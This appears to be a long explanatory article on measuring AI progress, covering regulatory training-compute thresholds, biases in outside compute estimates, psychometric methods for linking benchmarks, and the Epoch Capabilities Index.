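Recital 111 of the Act counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The student's total in the table above would therefore include at least the second row. Under the Commission's guidelines, either estimator is acceptable, and the estimate should be within 30% of the true figure. Outsiders can seldom get that close using chip-hours, because assuming a utilisation of 50% when the true figure is 34.5% already produces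 a 45% error. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that borderline cases will still need individual assessment.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or they expect it to. PPC Land reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to produce it. A regulator could use these notices to convert all developers' estimates to a common basis, even if the public never sees them.

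California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European recital, this definition doesn't mention synthetic data. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it used.

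EU law, California law and Epoch AI's database count training compute by different rules, so the same model can have three different totals. None of these rules adjusts for number format, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do the same number of operations in about half the chip-time without changing the total.

### Estimates without published inputs

Leading developers now rarely publish token counts or chip-hours for their best models, and analysts have to infer compute from whatever is visible.

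One way to estimate a model's undisclosed training compute is from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to find how much compute would match the model's scores. To check the method, it holds back some of the scores and tests whether the estimate stays reasonable.

Estimating a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores assumes that the model uses compute about as efficiently as the reference models do. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI restricted the comparison to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If a better method later reaches the same scores with a third of the compute, a curve fitted to the older models gives an estimate three times too high. Reinforcement learning can cause the same error when it raises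 scores by more than its share of compute would suggest. The error grows as methods improve, unless newer models with known compute replace the old reference set. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

Prices and speeds offer another route. An analyst guesses the developer's profit margin, works out how much chip-time each token costs, and from that infers the number of active parameters. The final step assumes a ratio r of training tokens to active parameters. Then D = r × N, and

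compute = 6 × r × N².

Because N is squared, overestimating the model's size by 40% almost doubles the compute estimate. When N is inferred from serving speed, which depends on how fast chips can read the weights, mistaking 16-bit weights for 8-bit ones can double the estimate of N and quadruple the compute estimate.

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates against a developer's own account. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

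Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who had estimated the compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from their prices, revised his figures in backslashN's thread. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, and now guessed 450 billion and 60:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute from 6 × r × N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
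| After | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate fell by a factor of 4.2, with each change accounting for about half of the drop. He also lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40% to keep the model's size consistent with its price. He switched the assumed training format from 8-bit to 16-bit too, so the implied number of H100s only halved, from 50,000 to 25,000.

Nesov chose the new figures to fit under Anthropic's ceiling, and other combinations would fit too, so they are not measurements either. A splice needs paired readings for the same models, but Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit for most of the models. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for a model below that limit must be at least three times the true value, but nobody can calculate the average error from this. Nesov also notes that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have exceeded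 the limit.

The size of a training run can't be inferred from spending either. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation takes about 80 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $160 million, less than 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest can go to serving customers, experiments and other training runs, so a fourfold yearly rise in spending is compatible with almost any growth in the largest run.

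### The growth rate and a shared bias

Epoch AI's trends page, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The trend follows models in the top five by compute, and Epoch AI puts its total rise at about 10,000-fold. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The estimate has barely changed from an earlier fit in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which gave 4.8 times a year with an interval of 4.1 to 5.6.

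All these figures predate Kaplan's disclosure. An interval based on the scatter around a trend line can't include an error that most recent estimates share, but the formula for a false step shows how much such an error would matter. Suppose the record runs evenly from the start of 2020 to the end of 2026, the fitted rate is 5 times a year, and every estimate after some date is too high by the same factor. The true growth rate would then be:

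| Recent estimates too high by | Bias starts in January 2024 | Bias starts in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 times a year | 4.6 times a year |
| 3 times | 4.0 times a year | 4.5 times a year |
| 10 times | 3.1 times a year | 3.9 times a year |

A threefold overestimate of compute since 2024 would lower the growth rate to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Even with a tenfold overestimate, compute would be more than tripling every year, so the finding of rapid growth would still hold.

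The table probably exaggerates the problem, because Kaplan described only Claude models, and the largest run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4. If a quarter of the estimates since 2024 were three times too high and the rest were right, the true rate would be about 4.7. However, picking the top five models by estimated compute favours those whose estimates are too high. If these errors have grown as developers publish less, the selection adds some upward bias to the recent part of the trend.

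Estimates of recent changes in the growth rate are much less reliable. In a trend fitted only to 2025 and 2026, a threefold overestimate beginning in January 2026 would make a true growth rate of 2.2 times a year look like 5. Overestimates also affect levels. If all recent estimates are three times too high, the trend crosses any given threshold about eight months later than the chart shows, and fewer models are above 10²⁶ FLOP than Epoch AI's projections suggest.

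Epoch AI's database records how it estimated each model's compute, so an analyst can fit a separate offset for the models without published inputs. If those models all came after January 2024, the offset would remove a constant bias of any size, but it would also nearly double the uncertainty of the slope, widening the interval for annual growth from 4–6 times to roughly 3.3–7.3 times. Dropping those models also avoids the bias, but most of the remaining models are open, and their compute may not grow at the same rate as that of the largest closed models.

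## Linking tests through shared test-takers or shared questions

Unlike training compute, a test score has no unit outside its own test, so 60% means little unless you know how hard the questions were. School testing programmes have the same problem because they have to replace questions that students have already seen and still report results on one scale. Truong and Koyejo (2025) argue in *AI Measurement Science* that these programmes' methods apply directly to AI benchmarks, with models as the test-takers.

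### Two designs for connecting tests

If one class averages 70% on an old test and another class averages 60% on a new one, the new test may be harder or the second class may be weaker. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several designs for distinguishing these explanations, two of which can also be used for AI.

In a *shared-taker* design, the same people take both tests, so any difference between the average scores on the two tests comes from the tests. In a *shared-question* design, different groups take the two tests, but some questions appear in both. Suppose the second group scores lower overall but gets 65% of the shared questions right, while the first group gets 50%. The second group is then the stronger one, so its lower overall score must come from a harder test.

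| Design | In schools | In AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared takers | One class takes both tests | Testers run old models on the new suite | Students tire, and developers withdraw old models |
| Shared questions | Two classes take tests with some questions in common | Testers keep old tasks in the new suite | Questions leak, or work differently in new surroundings |

Giving two tests to the same takers is easier with models than with students. Students get tired or learn from the first test, so careful studies have half of them take the tests in reverse order. A model that starts each test afresh has neither problem. But an old model may score too close to zero on a new suite to help link it to the old one.

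A shared-question design depends on its anchor, the set of questions that appear in both tests. Moses cites a long-standing recommendation to share at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test. The shared questions should have about the same average difficulty as the full tests and appear in similar positions in both. In 2025, ARC Prize used shared systems for most of its comparisons and shared puzzles for its o3 estimate.

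When two tests share questions, an analyst can link them in two steps. The first uses scores from the group that took the new test to link that test to the shared questions, and the second uses scores from the group that took the old test to link the shared questions to the old test. Another method estimates how a single group combining both sets of test-takers would have scored on each test. Moses reports that the two-step method is less biased when the groups differ a lot in ability, as successive generations of AI models do.

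### A model for single questions

Both designs work better with a model of how ability turns into right answers. The usual one is

probability of a right answer = σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. This is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks, applied to one question at a time. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance if the slope is 2, but only 62% if the slope is 0.5. A question with a steep slope therefore separates test-takers of similar ability better.

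The *Rasch model* gives every question the same slope, so the number of right answers contains all the information about a test-taker's ability, regardless of which questions were answered correctly. With unequal slopes, two test-takers with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, fitted models of this kind to the answers of more than 5,000 language models on six benchmarks. From 28,632 questions they chose 858 that together reproduce the six benchmark scores with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. An anchor can therefore be quite small if its questions are well chosen. They also made a second short version that shares no questions with the first, for people who need to test a model repeatedly.

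### Mean-sigma linking, step by step

The formula depends only on a × (θ − b), so the scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Software therefore sets the scale by convention, usually by giving the tested group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose testers fit the model to an old suite with 2024 models and to a new suite with 2026 models. Zero means the average 2024 model on one scale and the average 2026 model on the other. Four tasks appear in both suites, with these invented difficulties:

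| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.35 | 1.12 |

The tasks look easier on the new scale because the newer models are better. *Mean-sigma linking* finds the line that gives the shared tasks the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

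1. Divide the standard deviations to get the scaling factor, A = 1.35 / 1.12 = 1.2.
2. Use the means to get the shift, B = 0.9 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 1.5.
3. Convert every ability and difficulty with old = 1.2 × new + 1.5, and divide every slope by 1.2.

The average 2026 model, at 0 on the new scale, is at 1.5 on the old one. A model at 0.5 moves to 2.1, and a new task with a difficulty of 2.0 moves to 3.9. If that task had a slope of 1.2, its slope becomes 1.0. Because the conversion changes only the units, the model's predicted chance of solving the task stays at 14%, whether calculated as σ(1.2 × (0.5 − 2.0)) on the new scale or σ(1.0 × (2.1 − 3.9)) on the old one.

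The same arithmetic works for shared takers, with the models' abilities in place of the tasks' difficulties. Unlike ordinary regression, it gives the same line whether you convert from the new scale to the old or the reverse. But it is sensitive to noise. If the new difficulties are estimated from very few attempts, errors widen their spread and make A too small.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main survey of what US schoolchildren know, once used a similar method to extend a series backwards. Its mathematics scale began in 1977–78, but its analysts also had an older test from 1972–73. They took the exercises from both tests, converted the percentage of right answers on each to log-odds, and fitted lines between the two years (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*).

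### Linking in pairs or fitting everything at once

A series with many tests needs many links, and errors build up across them as they do across splices. The SAT, a US university admissions test, has a long chain of such links. Moses cites a study that found drift in its verbal and mathematics scales between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, each new version of the SAT was linked to four old ones, so that one bad link would stand out and have less influence.

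A joint fit uses all the data together to find the abilities, slopes and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. If P is the predicted probability of a right answer, each right answer contributes P and each wrong answer contributes 1 − P, and the fit maximises the product. Questions that a model never attempted are left out of the product. Truong and Koyejo handle missing answers this way in a collection of 172 models and 217,268 questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index is also a joint fit, but to whole benchmarks rather than individual questions.

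The test results still have to be linked by shared models or tasks. If the 2024 models took only the old tasks and the 2026 models took only the new ones, adding 1 to every ability and difficulty in one half would change no prediction. The data therefore can't determine the offset between the halves, and any estimate of it comes from an assumption in the software.

A joint fit uses more of the data than linking tests in a chain of pairs, but it can make it harder to notice that a shared task's difficulty has changed. Linking in pairs produces two separate difficulty estimates for each shared task, so an analyst can see whether one task has shifted relative to the others. A joint fit assumes that each task has one difficulty throughout. If that is false, the error affects the ability estimates for all the models, and the analyst has to look for it in the differences between predicted and actual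 answers. Adding new data to a joint fit can also change the estimates for old models.

Perfect scores are also a problem, because a higher ability estimate always fits them better, so there is no finite best estimate. NAEP's contractor had planned to estimate students' abilities and question difficulties together in 1984. Haertel reports that the contractor gave up this plan because many students had answered every question correctly, others had done worse than chance, and some had seen too few questions. The analysts instead estimated the distribution of ability across groups of students. Saturated AI benchmarks produce the same kind of data.

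### When linked scores are interchangeable

A formula can connect almost any two tests, including two that have nothing to do with each other. Testing specialists reserve the word *equating* for links so good that a score on one test can replace a score on the other for any purpose. Moses lists the requirements, which he describes as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full:

- **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same ability. ARC-AGI-3 fails this condition as a successor to ARC-AGI-2, because it scores the efficiency of moves in a game.
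- **Equal and high reliability.** Both tests are equally precise. A model with a 50% chance on each question has an 18% chance of scoring at least 60% on a 30-question test, but almost no chance on a 500-question test. A weak model's developer would prefer the short test.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score. Regression fails this condition.
- **Same result in every population.** The link is the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to estimate it.

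Moses also requires that testing conditions be the same and that no test-taker, whatever their ability, have a reason to prefer one test over another.

The population condition is the easiest to check with data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced measures of how far the link differs between groups. For a score x on one test, the basic measure is

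√(sum of w × (group's link at x − overall link at x)²) / s,

where w is each group's share of the test-takers and s is the standard deviation of scores on the other test. Suppose an old score of 60% converts to 40% for one developer's models and to 50% for everyone else's, the two groups are equally large, and the overall link gives 45%. If s is 20 points, the measure is 5 / 20 = 0.25. A gap that large would distort any comparison between the developer and its competitors.

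When the conditions fail, weaker kinds of link may remain:

| Link | When analysts use it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical scaling | The tests measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty | Growth on one scale, though the amount depends on the method |
| Concordance | The tests measure similar but different things, such as the SAT and its rival, the ACT | Comparisons in the group studied, but not necessarily in its subgroups |
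| Prediction | The same people took both tests | A best guess in one direction, for one population |

Linking an AI benchmark to a harder successor is at best vertical scaling, and linking two coding benchmarks from different developers is closer to a concordance. Moses cites a rule that analysts should publish a concordance only if the scores have a correlation of at least 0.866. At that correlation, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other, while at 0.5 it reduces the uncertainty by only 13%.

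A high correlation between two tests across all models can also be misleading. If each test has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among leading models whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 1, it drops to 0.5. A link can therefore pass a correlation check on a leaderboard of weak and strong models and still be of little use for frontier models, where people most want it.

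### The 1986 reading anomaly

In 1986, NAEP's reading scores for 17-year-olds fell sharply from their 1984 level. Scores for 9-year-olds fell less, and scores for 13-year-olds rose slightly. Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director said "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem" if the falls were real. State officials and commercial test publishers had seen nothing similar.

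Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Officials also considered the *Challenger* disaster, which had happened on a day of testing, but it didn't explain the anomaly either. The remaining possible causes were changes in the test itself. Questions had moved to different places in the booklets and appeared next to different questions. Students also answered more background questions and took the test 22 days earlier, according to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*.

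A review panel chaired by Haertel noticed that scores had also spread out. It suggested that the changes had hurt weaker readers most. If so, adding a constant to every 1986 score would not have fixed the series. The 1984 scores may also have been too high, because stricter school requirements may have pushed more weak students to drop out. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the fall was real and blamed a shift away from phonics, but Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast.

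The existing data could not show whether the test or the students had changed, so in 1988 NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to comparable groups of students. Suppose the average was 100 in 1984 on the old version and 90 in 1986 on the new one, and that the 1988 groups average 100 on the old version and 92 on the new. Scores on the new version are then 8 points lower for comparable students, so the 1986 students would have averaged about 98 on the old version, and only 2 points of the 10-point fall reflect a change in the students.

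The actual results followed the same pattern as this invented example. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. They still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left those results out of its trend report. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes the researchers' rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The researchers also advised NAEP to use a new question for long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

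The episode showed that a question's difficulty also depends on what surrounds it, so keeping the wording identical does not make the question a fixed anchor. When NAEP modernised its long-term test in 2004, it therefore ran the old and new procedures side by side, and kept science questions in the old version's booklets so that the reading and mathematics questions would have the same context as before. Haertel reports that the two versions differed by just a few points.

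Never changing the measure also causes problems. NAEP dropped science from the same long-term series because the questions were badly out of date and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements.

### How anchors drift in AI tests

Leaked questions are the best-known problem. In the mean-sigma example, suppose task 4 leaks into the training data of the 2026 models, and its difficulty on the new scale drops from 1.0 to 0.0. The scaling factor rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the shift from 1.5 to 2.1. A model at 0.5 on the new scale now converts to 2.9 instead of 2.1, even though its ability hasn't changed.

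The leak is also hard to trace. Task 3, which did not leak, now lies farthest from the fitted line, so an analyst who removed the worst-fitting task would remove the wrong one. Using more anchors makes the link much less sensitive to a single bad one. If both scales have the same unit and only the shift is unknown, one task that drifts by 1 moves the estimated shift by 0.25 with four anchors and by 0.05 with twenty. NAEP's long-term reading test had 195 questions in 1994. When three of them began to behave differently, NAEP treated them as new questions and re-estimated their difficulty.

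Correcting an answer key also breaks a series, and it affects the best models most. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model can score only about 95%. The table shows what happens when the benchmark's owner fixes them:

| Questions the model really solves | Score with the faulty key | Gain in points after the fix | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 0.10 |
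| 80% | 76.0% | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| 98% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 1.29 |

Correcting errors in a test's answer key partway through a series makes the leading models appear to improve suddenly, while leaving the errors in place makes progress appear to stall just below 95%. Testers who have saved the models' answers can avoid the problem by re-marking them with the corrected key, which costs almost nothing.

Once a developer withdraws a model, its old scores remain but nobody can run it on a new suite. Testers can instead use models with downloadable weights, which stay available, as the shared test-takers. The link then holds only if closed models would have responded to the new suite in the same way, which is the population condition again. A developer may also update a model without changing its name, so testers need to record the exact version.

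Changes to prompts, tools or inference budgets (the amount of computing a model may use on each task) resemble the changes in NAEP's booklets. Changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by up to about 80 points. A tester who changes the harness and the tasks together can't tell which change moved the scores. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, changed its testing software when it revised its task suite. In such cases, the 1988 experiment suggests running some of the same models under the old and new conditions at the same time. The models should span a range of abilities, because the effect may differ between weak and strong ones, as it probably did among NAEP's readers.

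### Testing a 2025 link on 2026 models

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 make it possible to see how well a link holds up, because ARC Prize has published scores on both for systems from two different years:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek r1 (2025 results) | 15.8% | 0.3% | 4.1 |
| o1-pro (2025 results) | about 50% | 1% | 4.6 |
| 2024 competition winner (2025 results) | 53.5% | 3% | 3.6 |
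| o3 (2025 results) | 75.7% | 4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026 results) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026 results) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 1.2 |

A link between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fitted to 2025 scores greatly underpredicts the ARC-AGI-2 scores of two later models. Mean-sigma linking on the four pairs of scores from 2025, in log-odds, gives a scaling factor of 1.03 and a shift of −4.2, which looks like a simple and fairly consistent link. From the 2026 ARC-AGI-1 scores, it predicts 32% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% for GPT-5.6, but they scored 83.9% and 92.5%.

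The 2025 data were thin, but their errors would have to be very large to explain a miss of more than 50 points.

Saturation explains part of the discrepancy. The top models tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that the last 1.5% may be unsolvable or wrongly marked. If 98.5% is the true maximum, the falls for the two 2026 models become 2.2 and 2.1, which are closer together but still only about half the 2025 average. The predictions rise to 45% and 63%, which are still far too low.

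ARC-AGI-2 must therefore have become easier for models relative to ARC-AGI-1. Developers may have trained on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 once it was public, which would be drift. Or the models may have improved most at skills that ARC-AGI-2 requires and ARC-AGI-1 doesn't, in which case the two tests never measured quite the same ability. Only the second explanation involves real progress in a capability trend. Testing the same models on newly written, unpublished puzzles of both kinds could help distinguish these explanations. If the models did much worse on the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than on the old ones, but about equally well on new and old ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, leaked or over-practised questions would be the likelier cause.

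## Putting many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The 2025 link between the two ARC-AGI tests failed because it depended on a single pair of tests, and one had become easier relative to the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks in one statistical fit, so a change in any one of them distorts the index less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. Epoch AI publishes the index with newer data and has since changed its statistical method.

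### Fitting one curve to 1,324 scores

The method applies the S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

The index gives every model one capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend in the capabilities comes from the scores alone.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, whose prompts and software can differ from model to model. The researchers dropped every model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. They also left out systems built for one test.

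A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of (actual score − predicted score)², with a small penalty on large values. The typical remaining error is about 10 percentage points per score.

### Comparing two models that never took the same test

A small invented example shows how the fit connects models. Model A took only benchmark X, model B took only benchmark Y, and model M took both:

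| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – |
| M | 88% | 27% |
| B | – | 50% |

Set the difficulty of X to 0 and both slopes to 1. The log-odds of a score then equal C − D, and the rest is subtraction:

1. On X, A's 73% gives log-odds of 1 and M's 88% gives log-odds of 2. Their capabilities are therefore 1 and 2.
2. On Y, M's 27% gives log-odds of −1. M is one unit below the difficulty of Y, which must be 3.
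3. B's 50% on Y means that its capability equals the difficulty, so it is also 3.

B is two units above A, and the curve predicts that B would score 95% on X.

This comparison depends entirely on M. If M had memorised part of X and scored 95% there instead of 88%, its capability would be estimated at 2.9, and both Y's difficulty and B's capability at 3.9. B would gain 0.9 units even though none of its scores had changed.

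The example also assumes a value for the slope of Y. If the slope were 2, M's score would put the difficulty of Y at 2.5, and B would also drop to 2.5. Finding the right slope requires a second shared model. If that model scores 50% on X, it should score about 5% on Y with a slope of 1, and under 1% with a slope of 2. With dozens of shared models, the fit can estimate every slope, and one odd score has much less influence.

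### Fixing the zero and the unit

Like the scale for single questions, this one has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers have to choose them.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. These numbers mean little alone, so the researchers suggest reading differences as fractions of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is above GPT-4 by about half of that gap.

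The published index fixes two models instead of a benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150, which gives

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

In the 2025 fit, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81. The two anchors were therefore 0.84 units apart, and one unit equaled about 24 ECI points.

### How the growth rate changes with the choices

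In the main fit, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Ho and colleagues then varied the data:

| Data | Units per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main fit, models from 2023 onwards | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Benchmarks dropped at random, 100 times | 0.54 (median) | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Data before 2023 included | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

Dropping benchmarks at random barely changes the middle estimate, so the trend doesn't depend on a few tests. But the subsets all come from the same 38 benchmarks, many of which test mathematics and reasoning, so this check can't show whether the whole collection underrepresents some kind of work.

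Including older data makes a bigger difference. It adds only about 100 scores from a handful of models, but these models strongly affect the slope because they extend the record by several years. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or the sparse data may have misplaced the early models. The two intervals barely overlap, which shows that neither accounts for the choice of starting date. Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021, but warns in *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

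When the researchers required less overlap, the estimated capabilities stayed similar, but more of them were implausibly high or low. Using other benchmarks instead of WinoGrande as the anchor also had very little effect. In principle, a new anchor changes only the scale's zero point and unit, but the penalty on large values makes the fit depend slightly on the scale.

The researchers also replaced the S-shaped curve with a *clipped-linear* one, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% and stays flat on either side. The clipped-linear curve explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

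The result gives more reason to trust the fit than the scale, because scores that can't distinguish two curves can't establish how far apart two capabilities are. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound because, although the order of the models comes mostly from the data, the equal spacing follows from the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. A different shape could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. This matters little for the finding that capability has risen a lot, but much more for claims about small changes in pace.

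### Testing for benchmark gaming

Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks or publish only their best results. To check for this, Ho and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on them. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks with good coverage. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups, using the same anchor in both so that the scales would match, and repeated the comparison with different anchors.

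Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Between 10 and 37% of the random splits, depending on the anchor, produced a gap at least as large.

The test therefore found no clear sign of gaming, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out an effect of this size. The test also can't detect practices that raise scores on both groups equally, such as training on large numbers of exam-style questions.

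### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

People write new benchmarks because current models do too well on the old ones, so the first scores on a new test are usually close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests, because all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

An invented case shows why. Three models with capabilities of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 take a new benchmark whose true slope is 4 and whose true difficulty is 3.2. The other rows are wrong curves that predict the same score for the best model:

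| Slope | Difficulty | Model at 2.0 | Model at 2.3 | Model at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 4 (true) | 3.2 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% |

The predictions in each column differ by less than 6 points, well within the fit's typical error of 10, so the scores are little help in determining which row is right. But the difficulties range from 2.9 to 5.0. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year, they will reach 50% in about six months according to the top row and in more than four years according to the bottom one.

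The difficulty estimate can also be too high by more than it can be too low. A slope that is too steep can make the benchmark look at most 0.6 units too easy, because the estimated difficulty can't fall below the best model's capability of 2.6, while a slope that is too shallow can make it look harder without limit. Once some models score near 50%, the fit can determine the slope, and an overestimated difficulty comes down.

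### The current index

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) cites better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons.

The Bayesian fit returns thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, rather than the single best set that a least-squares fit returns. Sets that explain the scores well appear more often. A model's published ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because every set contains all the models, an analyst can also count how often one model has a higher capability than another, which their separate intervals don't show.

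The fit also needs a rule for how far real scores stray from the curve. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses a *beta distribution*, which only allows values between 0 and 1. The average is the score p that the curve predicts, and

standard deviation = 2 × s × √(p × (1 − p)),

where s is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%. If s is 10 points, the noise shrinks to 4.4 points at a predicted score of 95%.

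Scores near the ends are still less informative, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve, α × p × (1 − p), gives the uncertainty about capability:

2 × s / (α × √(p × (1 − p))).

The uncertainty in a capability estimate based on one benchmark score is 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%. If the noise in scores were the same at every level, as in the old fit, the ratio would be 5.3. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple constant-noise model and finds that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4.

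Benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so the same improvement takes only 13 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

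Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. For a model that qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those outside that range. The rule prevents the index from rating a model solely on near-perfect or near-zero scores, but it could exclude a very strong model until testers have run it on enough hard benchmarks.

#### Perfect scores

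The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Two weeks after the new method came out, Tim H (2026) criticised this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

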